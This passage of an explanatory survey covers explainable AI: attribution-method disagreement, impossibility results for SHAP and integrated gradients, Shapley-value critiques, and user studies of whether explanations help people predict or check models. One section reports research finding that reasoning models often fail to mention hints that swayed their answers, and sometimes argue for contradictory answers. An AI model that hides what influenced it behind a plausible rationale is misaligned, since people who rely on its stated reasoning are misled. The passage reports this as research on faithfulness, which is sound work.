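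They compared six methods on several models and found that agreement varied greatly with the type of data.

- **Tables:** On data about criminal defendants, with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
- **Text:** For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.
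- **Images:** LIME and Kernel SHAP, applied to the same image regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. For integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, the correlation across pixels was 0.001.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because some methods measure sensitivity and others measure contribution. In the earlier linear model of default risk, age had a negative gradient but a positive contribution when the baseline was the average applicant. The results for tabular data fit this distinction. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

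In practice, users don't know which question they want an explanation to answer. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Developers can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

Explanations can also change because the model has changed. If income and spending almost always rise and fall together, one training run may produce a model that relies on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies on spending. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no method can rank every pair of features, describe each model faithfully and give the same ranking for every model. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. So when a ranking changes after retraining,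 both the old and the new ranking may be correct.

### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. The paper proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot in general support such conclusions.

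The following invented models show why. Each model has one feature, and the model's output follows straight lines between the points in the table and continues in the same direction beyond 2. The case to explain has a feature value of 2, and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +1 | Output rises |
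| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | No change |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

With only one feature, the attribution must equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. Models A, B and C get the same attribution although each responds differently to an increase in the feature. Models A and D behave identically near 2 but get different attributions because their outputs differ at the baseline of 0.

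The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Linearity extends the example in the table to models with many features. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but LIME and plain gradients are not complete.

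Suppose somebody wants to know whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. They may use any rule that turns attributions into an answer, including one that involves chance. Let Spec be the probability that the rule correctly answers "raises", and Sens the probability that it correctly answers "lowers", each for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

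Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

Always answering "raises" gives Spec = 1 and Sens = 0, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off than these, because a rising model and a falling model can have the same attributions, as A and B do. The rule then answers "lowers" with the same probability p for both models, so Spec is at most 1 − p and Sens is at most p. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every case and feature if the possible models include functions made of straight pieces, which neural networks can represent, and the baseline includes values some distance from the case.

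To test whether this worst case also occurs in real models, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output responded. They then checked whether attributions could predict if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

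Some questions about a model can still be answered despite the theorem. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour. For a very small change to the input of any smooth model, the gradient is enough to tell how the output changes. The gradient is 0.5 for model A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so it correctly distinguishes the three. For a larger change, one can run the model on the changed input and look at the output, as occlusion and counterfactual explanations do.

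Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs such a direct test needs. Suppose a model's output can change no faster than its input, and the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting the effect with five randomly chosen inputs, and the test gives no false positives. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of features, but the user knows exactly what question the test answers.

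### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

A different criticism concerns features that could not have affected the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, start from sets of features that guarantee a prediction, meaning that the output stays the same if those features keep their values, whatever the others are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise.

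*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives an example with two features that can be restated as a lending model. The model gives every first-time borrower a risk of 40, whatever their debt. Other borrowers get 10 with low debt and 50 with high debt. The applicant is a first-time borrower with high debt, so the predicted risk is 40. Being a first-time borrower guarantees this result, so debt is irrelevant to it.

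To calculate the Shapley values, they fill in an unknown feature by averaging over its possible values, which they treat as equally likely.

| What is known about the applicant | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 |
| First-time borrower | 40 |
| High debt | 45 |
| Both | 40 |

Adding "first-time borrower" raises the average by 5 if it comes first and lowers it by 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding "high debt" raises the average by 10 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5. The Shapley values therefore give all the credit to "high debt", which is irrelevant, even though "first-time borrower" settled the prediction.

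*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva found the same problem when they computed exact Shapley values for two decision trees published by other researchers. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a medical tree, and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe.

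A defender of Shapley values can reply that they measure something different. Debt does affect this model's output for other borrowers, and the calculation averages over such borrowers before it takes account of the applicant's first-time status. Shapley's conditions require a value of zero only for a feature that never changes the output, so the example does not violate them. Huang and Marques-Silva reject this reply because they cannot see how a high score for a feature that played no part in the decision could fail to mislead people. The dispute is about what "important" should mean, and the mathematics does not settle it. But a bar that shows only debt will mislead someone who asks why this applicant got a risk of 40.

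Marques-Silva and colleagues now blame the function v, which assigns an output to each set of known features, rather than Shapley's rule for dividing the total. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes new choices of v. One sets v to 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the lending example, first-time status then gets a score of 1 and debt gets 0. These scores no longer show how many points each feature added to the risk. For a large model, it can also be very hard to prove that a set of features guarantees the prediction.

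### Whether a rationale gives the real reasons

Deletion tests can't be applied directly to a rationale written by a language model, because the rationale may contain general knowledge that was never in the input. Researchers instead add something to the question that changes the model's answer, then check whether the rationale mentions it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges a hint that influenced their answers, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it. Among the models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet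 acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In the remaining cases, readers would have seen an argument for the answer with no mention of the hint.

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models repeatedly answered "yes" to both or "no" to both and wrote a coherent argument each time. Since the arguments support incompatible conclusions, the models were probably biased towards one answer before they wrote them. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in this way in 13% of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04% when it reasoned at length.

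The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ so much because the tests detect different failures. The reversed questions test whether the model's arguments contradict each other, and the hints test whether its written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. A model can argue consistently and still omit what changed its answer, and the steps it did write down can still be true.

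## Whether people can predict the model or find its faults

A faithful explanation is useful only if people learn something from it. Researchers often measure this with forward simulation, in which participants try to predict the model's output. Advice experiments instead show participants the output and score them on whether their own answer is correct.

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Someone who can predict all 100 of its outputs would be right on only 80 cases if they gave the same answers. A person who knows every true answer but nothing about the model could still predict 80 of its outputs by giving the true answers. Careful experiments therefore include as many wrong outputs as right ones, so that knowing the subject doesn't help people predict the model.

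Counterfactual simulation is a related test that uses a changed input. Participants may see the model's output for one input and then predict its output for an edited version. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), they instead have to change a feature so that the model gives a different output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this test to language models, comparing attributions put into words with rationales the models write themselves.

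### Reading the output off the explanation

Forward simulation is too easy if the explanation reveals the model's output. In a chart with signed bars, for example, the side with more total support is usually the model's answer, so participants can identify it without learning how the features affect the output.

In an online study of 335 people, Bin Rawshan and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. Participants used five features to predict an AI's labels for wines, patches of forest or people's incomes. They practised on 10 cases with feedback, then answered 18 test cases with the explanation visible and 18 without it. A comparison group never saw explanations.

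| Task | Signed bars visible in the test | Trained with signed bars, tested without | Never saw an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest type | 94.7% | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| Wine quality | 83.8% | 66.7% | 61.3% |
| Income | 85.8% | 79.7% | 68.4% |

On the forest task, participants predicted almost every label while they could see the bars, but without them they did no better than people who had never had an explanation. The other two tasks suggest some lasting learning. The evidence for such learning is weak, though the paper describes it as a general trend. The paper compared signed bars and unsigned importance scores with the untrained group on each of three tasks, and only one of the six differences was statistically significant (unsigned scores for wine, 69.1% against 61.3%).

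To find out how people used the charts, the researchers built a computer model of each strategy that students had described in the earlier think-aloud study and checked which model best fitted each participant's answers. About 14% of participants seemed to be guessing. Everyone else who could see signed bars appeared to add them up. Once the bars were gone, 32% to 65%, depending on the task, still estimated each feature's contribution from memory and added up the results. The rest relied on a few features that they thought mattered in every case, as did the people who had never seen an explanation. Among people with unsigned scores, 22% to 35% relied on a few features in this way even while the scores were on the screen. One student in the think-aloud study had given up on the scores because "sometimes it was wrong anyway".

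### Heatmaps with a known error

Baer and colleagues designed a forward simulation test in which the explanation could not reveal the output, and they controlled exactly how correct the explanation was. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw a curve of 200 points and predicted whether an AI would call it Class A or Class B. Each curve contained a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), 30 points long, at a random position. The rest of the curve varied randomly and had bumps of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to know which bump mattered. The heatmap marked where to look, but not whether to look for a peak or a valley.

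One group saw heatmaps in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers moved the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the true one by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. They could see the heatmaps throughout. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

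| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Standard deviation (points) | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

For each comparison, the researchers tested whether accuracy fell and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 points or more, equal to two extra errors in 20 trials. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. They found no fall from 70% to 55% and could rule out one of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated fall of 6.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7.

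Participants with 70% overlap were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. Baer and colleagues interpret these results as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference, but a steady decline that reached chance at about 70% would produce similar averages.

With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted the AI on at least 80% of the test curves, while many others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Misplaced heatmaps thus reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

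Most people who saw perfect heatmaps could not name the rule. Of the 23 high scorers in that group, 12 named it, 9 described a wrong pattern and 2 reported none. Some of the other 11 may have learned to respond to the shape under the highlight without being able to describe it. Across all groups, 23 participants described only the heatmap, for example by saying that the AI focused on the "hot areas". People also judged their own understanding poorly. With 55% overlap, where accuracy was close to chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who had perfect heatmaps.

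Instead of training an AI, the researchers generated the curves and treated each curve's true class as the AI's answer, which let them set exactly how correct the heatmaps were. But the simulated AI was always right, so the study cannot show whether people would notice a model using a bad rule. Real attribution methods also make errors other than sideways shifts, and an overlap of 85% does not correspond to any particular score on a deletion test. Every group had a heatmap, so the study also can't show whether the badly placed ones were merely useless or drew attention away from the right bump.

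### Earlier tests with real models

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on neural networks that classified film reviews or predicted income. The 32 participants, all students with some training in computing or statistics, gave 2,166 responses. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. The new cases came without explanations, so explanations could not reveal the outputs students had to predict. In the counterfactual test, students predicted outputs for edited inputs, before and after seeing explanations for the originals.

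LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points, give or take 8.8. Prototype-based explanations raised it by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6, in the counterfactual test. The paper reports 20 estimates, broken down by type of data and test. Only these two were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance alone. The other 18 ranged from −2.6 to +7.4 points, with margins of roughly 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed useful effects. Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

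An attribution may not help people predict a model's output when the input changes. In one case, the model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, then switched to negative when three words changed. LIME had given those words tiny weights, so a student who trusted it would have expected the rating to stay positive. Only 7 of 13 responses to this case were correct after students had seen an explanation.

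Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that Hase and Bansal's students always saw the unexplained examples first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Their study, with 1,150 people, gave each participant only one kind of training. In each of three sessions, participants saw five new images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven others without explanations. They could look back at the training images, so they relied less on memory. A control group saw maps that marked visually striking areas and had nothing to do with the model.

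The researchers compared six attribution methods on three tasks. In the first, a model trained on biased data told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second task was to tell apart two plant families by their leaves, which is hard for a novice. The third used two species of fox that a standard classifier often confused. The table shows accuracy after the last session.

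| Training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Input gradients | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM greatly helped people discover that the model used the background. The best methods helped a little with the leaves, and none of the six reliably helped with the foxes. Methods that scored higher on a deletion test were no more helpful and, if anything, slightly less so. Colin and colleagues found that helpfulness was better predicted by how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. People can easily name highlighted snow and tell it from grass, but a highlighted ear could belong to either species of fox.

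In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked the same people to identify both the model's output and the true answer. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one study, participants saw a bird with four Grad-CAM maps, one for each of four possible species, but no species names. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Question | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
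|---|---|---|
| Which species did the model predict? | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Which species is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |

When the model was wrong, participants using the maps could still identify its output about half the time, but they did no better than chance at finding the correct species. In a separate study, participants saw one prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

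Participants also struggled with models that have built-in explanations. BagNet adds up the evidence on its heatmaps and predicts the species with the largest total, so participants could identify its prediction by choosing the reddest map. They did so for 50.4% of the bird pictures that the model classified correctly and 30.0% of those it got wrong. Kim and colleagues also tested ProtoTree, which compares parts of a picture with prototypes, as ProtoPNet does. Participants' similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's scores.

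### A clear model with a large mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a linear model and showed some participants its exact weights, which avoided the poor explanations of complex models that might account for these results. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its output. All groups saw the same apartments and, with rare exceptions, the same predicted prices.

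In the first two experiments, participants also guessed what the model would predict. As expected, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, while those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model guessed worse than the other groups. People followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although the model's predictions for ordinary apartments were better than their own.

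The researchers also included an apartment that the model badly overpriced. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the model's weights could have spotted the problem from this figure, but in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than people who did not see the weights.

There was no such difference in the third experiment, in which participants estimated the prices of all the apartments before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the unusual combination of rooms. They also thought that participants who correctly guessed the model's high price might then have stuck too close to it. In the fourth experiment, they no longer asked participants to guess the model's price, and they warned half of them that the combination of rooms was unusual. People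 who saw the weights again corrected the price less, but only if they had not been warned.

A clear model can still help people find faults. The researchers designed the overpriced apartment by looking at the weights and working out where the model would fail. They were searching for a fault and had time to do so, whereas participants were pricing one apartment after another.

### Cues that nobody suspects

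People often explain a model to find its faults. The hardest faults to find are the ones no one has thought to look for. For example, a model might learn to diagnose arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray, and work well until another hospital uses it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such misleading cues. They gave the training images of one class a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if this moved more than 85% of those images to the class trained with the cue, and as sound if every cue moved fewer than 10%.

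Saliency maps of tagged images highlighted the tag when a faulty model relied on it, but they often highlighted it for sound models too. The researchers scored each map on its similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. For input gradients on dog photographs, the score was 0.71 with the faulty model and 0.76 with the sound one. Someone who saw the highlighted tag could easily have rejected the sound model. Maps for the blurred background were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

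In another study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Only some knew that the classifier might rely on a misleading cue. The table gives the median ratings for the faulty model.

| Explanation | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
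| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Among people who received no warning, those who saw explanations were more hesitant about the faulty model than those who did not, but their median rating was a neutral 3. People who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so their ratings did not distinguish the two models. The only group to reject the faulty model had both a warning and explanations from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies. Because the user chooses the concept, someone must already suspect a tag before using TCAV to test it.

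Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found that explanations can contain much more evidence of a fault than people notice. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple computer-generated images, then trained a classifier to classify models as faulty or sound using only their explanations. Given a single heatmap from a model it had not seen before, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the cue, compared with 50% for guessing. But it had learned from the explanations of 140 models labelled as faulty or sound, whereas a person deciding whether to trust a model usually has only that model's explanations.

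Without being told, people discovered that the husky model relied on the background. The model had misclassified half of the images they saw, and the highlighted background was something they could recognise and name. The evidence that people can learn how a model behaves from its explanations is strongest under these conditions. It is much weaker when the model distinguishes similar-looking classes, or when the available images lack the cue that would mislead it.

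## Why an account of the model may not verify its answer

Someone who knows how a model behaves still has to decide whether its latest answer is right. Fok and Weld argue that most explanations don't help with this, however well they describe the model. They make this argument to explain why advice experiments so rarely find that explanations lead to complementary performance.

### The argument

The argument has three premises.

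1. To beat both the AI and their own unaided performance, people must tell good advice from bad, case by case.
2. This takes information about whether the recommended answer is correct, and getting that information must take less effort than solving the problem.
3. An attribution reports which features moved the model's output, and it does so in the same way whether the output is right or wrong.

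Fok and Weld conclude that attributions and other explanations that only describe how the model reached its answer will rarely lead to complementary performance, even if the description is exact. They limit this claim to decisions about single cases and accept that explanations can help developers debug or audit a model.

If an AI is right on 80% of cases and a person on 70%, the person scores 80% by always following the AI and about 75% by following it on a random half of the cases. To score above 80%, the person has to tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

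*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* measures how much this choice matters. It considers cases where the person and the AI disagree, and separates two kinds of loss:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / Δ
- Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / Δ

R is the best score anyone could reach by choosing between the two answers, B is the participant's actual score, and Rₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the participant does. Δ is the difference between R and the higher of the scores that the AI and the person each get alone.

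Suppose two people each disagree with an AI on the same ten cases, and the AI is right on six of them and the people on four. One person follows the AI on exactly those six and gets all ten right. The other also follows it six times, but it is right on only four of those, so this person gets six right overall. Both follow the AI equally often, so the whole difference is discrimination loss, the loss from failing to tell when the AI is right.

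The paper applies this to the part of Bansal and colleagues' experiment that used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and no type of explanation significantly reduced that loss. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the main estimate of R scores the ideal decision maker on the same data it learned from. A more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

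### Easy to check, hard to solve

Fok and Weld illustrate verification with an AI that judges whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Given only a yes or no, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, and has to solve only the mazes where the drawn path fails. This could lead to complementary performance even if the AI is less accurate than the person. An experiment with mazes, described later, found such a benefit.

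They compare the path to a certificate in computer science. One well-known problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. A network of 20 points has about 3.5 billion possible colourings, but if it has 40 connections, checking a proposed colouring takes only 40 comparisons. For problems in the class NP, a "yes" answer comes with a proof that is quick to check, even if finding it may take very long. The comparison is only about a person's effort, since computers solve mazes easily.

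A valid path proves that the answer is "yes", but if the highlighted path runs into a wall, another path may still work. If the AI answers "no", it has no path to draw, so to prove its answer it would have to highlight an unbroken wall between the entrance and the exit.

Small changes to the question can also make the explanation useless. Suppose the maze has three exits, and the AI says which is nearest and draws a path to it. Fok and Weld predict that this would not lead to complementary performance, because the path doesn't show how far away the other two exits are. They predict success if the AI draws the shortest path to each exit, but that seems less certain. If the drawn paths are 30, 34 and 41 steps long, the person can confirm that each exit is reachable in that many steps, but not that the second exit has no path of 28 steps. The person has less to search but still has to trust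 the AI that no shorter path exists.

The other pair of examples uses highlighted text. The two explanations look the same on screen, but only the first lets the reader verify the answer. In the first, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so. The reader can accept the answer after reading that one sentence. In the second, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. That sentence is positive, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. To check the label, the reader has to read the rest of the review, which is the original task.

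Research on human groups gives the argument some independent support. Fok and Weld cite work by the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues, who call a solution demonstrable if someone who has found it can show the others that it is right. On mathematical puzzles of this kind, a group needs only one member with the correct answer, provided the others know enough to recognise it. Fok and Weld place predictions about loans and recidivism at the other extreme, where there may be no demonstrable solution.

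### Good reasons for wrong answers

An explanation that doesn't verify the answer could still serve as a warning if wrong answers usually came with bad explanations, like the highlight outside the lung in the earlier cancer example. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such warnings rarely improve decisions.

The AI may be "plausible but wrong", giving a credible reason for a mistaken answer. It may also be "right for the wrong reason", and a doctor who sees the faulty reason might then reject a correct diagnosis. Even a doctor who avoids this mistake has to examine the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

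Invented figures for 100 scans show how the two problems limit the benefit.

| Highlight | AI right | AI wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the lung | 76 | 16 | 83% |
| Outside the lung | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| All scans | 80 | 20 | 80% |

An odd highlight is informative because the AI is right on only half of the scans that have one, but these scans include only 4 of the AI's 20 errors. On the other 92 scans, a sensible highlight should raise the doctor's confidence in the AI only from 80% to 83%. If the doctor takes over the eight scans with odd highlights and is right on 70% of them, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 81.6%. This small gain is complementary performance, but the doctor could easily lose it by becoming less careful when the highlights look sensible.

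In some tasks, the information on the screen does not determine the outcome. Suppose that 60 of 100 borrowers with both missed payments and high debt will default. The lending model from the earlier examples gives all 100 a risk of 70 and the same two bars, 35 for missed payments and 25 for high debt, so a loan officer cannot use the bars to tell who will default. Predicting default for everyone is right 60 times, and no explanation of the prediction can improve on that. To do better, the officer would need new information, such as news that one borrower has just found a better job.

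### What an explanation adds for an ideal reasoner

The borrowers illustrate the result, mentioned earlier, that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction cannot help an ideal reasoner, who knows all the relevant probabilities. The proof in *Explanations are a Means to an End* compares this reasoner's average score with and without the explanation. If v is the information on the screen, s is the true state and u(a, s) is the payoff of action a, the score is

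R(v) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v] ]

The inner average is over the possible states given v, and the outer one is over cases. Let x be the features, ŷ the model's prediction and z the explanation. If a fixed procedure computes z from x and ŷ, anyone who has x and ŷ could in principle compute z too. Seeing it therefore changes no probabilities:

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The best action in every case is then the same with and without the explanation, so R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ). For the borrowers, the probability of default is 60% both before and after the reasoner sees the bars. Random sampling, as in LIME, doesn't change the result, because the random numbers are unrelated to whether the borrower repays.

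The same reasoning applies to the recommendation. The model computes ŷ from the features, so an ideal reasoner who sees all of them gains nothing from the AI's advice. This reasoner would not need the path through the maze either, because they could work it out from the maze itself. The result therefore does not distinguish attributions from explanations that verify an answer.

An explanation can help people only where they fall short of an ideal reasoner, by saving them effort or telling them something they did not know about the model or the task. A path drawn through a maze saves almost all the work of searching it, but a bar chart of feature attributions for a borrower saves little, because the loan officer still has to judge whether the borrower will repay.

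*Explanations are a Means to an End* describes three kinds of imperfect decision maker:

- **Misinformed:** This person takes in the features imperfectly, perhaps by overlooking a phrase in a long review. An explanation helps if it is easier to use than the features themselves.
- **Careless:** This person has the right information but doesn't always choose the best action. An explanation may help them estimate how likely the prediction is to be correct, and so how much weight to give it.
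- **Uninformed:** This person knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the truth, and so cannot judge an explanation either. Only direct information about the truth would help, such as the probability that the AI is right.

Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the paper, finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as part of explainable AI (*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*).

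The framework can also estimate how much explanations could improve decisions on a task before anyone runs an experiment. The first step is to compare the score an ideal reasoner would get using the features with the score from the best fixed choice. In the paper's medical example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, while no biopsy always scores 0.5. Using each patient's data raised the ideal score by about 0.12 over the best fixed choice, an increase of roughly a quarter. The second step is to estimate how much of this information people's unaided decisions already contain. If they contain nearly all of it, an explanation can add little.

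The analysis found that most of the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' sentiment tasks added almost nothing to what people already knew from the reviews. Their estimated effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. Explanations could help more in Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, because people were poor at the task. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 points compared with showing the recommendation alone, and showing similar examples raised it by 8.

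Highlighting random words raised participants' accuracy by 7 points. Random highlights carry no information about the review or the model, so much of the gain probably came from participants following the AI more often, which helped because the AI was far more accurate than they were. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* found that the AI alone outperformed the participants under all the explanation conditions it analysed.

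### Whether people have to check the answer

*Explanations are a Means to an End* disputes the claim that explanations must be verifiable to aid decisions. A statement of the AI's overall accuracy can help people make better use of what they know, even though it is the same for every case and so can't verify any particular answer.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, both on cases a person finds easy and on cases they find hard. The person feels sure about half the cases and gets 95% of those right. They get only 45% of the other half right, so they score 70% alone. If they learn the AI's accuracy, they can keep their own answer when they feel sure and follow the AI otherwise. They would then score 87.5%, better than either alone, without checking any of the AI's recommendations.

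Fok and Weld can accept this example, because they agree that people may achieve complementary performance by recognising the cases where the AI tends to fail, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in the snow. But they deny that an explanation usually helps people recognise those cases.

The objection does show that their premise is too strong. People need to know whether they or the model is more likely to be right, which is easier than knowing whether the answer is right. This weaker requirement does little to strengthen the case for attributions, since they don't directly address either question. The disagreement is also partly about what "verification" means. Fok and Weld describe it as a matter of degree, so an explanation that helps the careless decision maker estimate the chance of an error would count as partial verification.

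### Whether an account of the model can expose its errors

A more serious objection is that people can compare an explanation with what they know about the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that without such knowledge, which they call intuition, an explanation derived only from the model cannot help people recognise the model's errors any better than they could from the prediction alone.

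One example is an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. From a highlight on "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but not whether the article is about sport.

A reader who knows the subject can judge a feature's relevance, meaning whether the model should use it at all, and its mechanism, meaning whether it pushes the prediction in a sensible direction. A judge might object to a prediction of rearrest because it relies on race, or because it treats more education as a sign of higher risk. So even if an attribution is computed in the same way for right and wrong answers, the reasons may look different to such a reader.

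Chen, Feng and colleagues asked 242 people to use a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. The screen showed an AI's prediction and highlighted one of the two features. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the names of the features with "A" and "B", which left them little basis for judging the AI. These participants agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

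Seventy of the participants who saw the names believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The table shows how often they agreed with the AI.

| AI's prediction | Education highlighted | Age highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the person's education | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| Contradicts the person's education | 22.1% | 25.0% |

When the prediction made sense to participants, highlighting the feature they considered more important raised agreement by 7 points. The prediction itself changed agreement by about 60 to 70 points, so participants seem mainly to have compared the AI's answer with their own. The researchers made up the predictions and measured only agreement, so the experiment cannot show that intuition helps people catch real errors.

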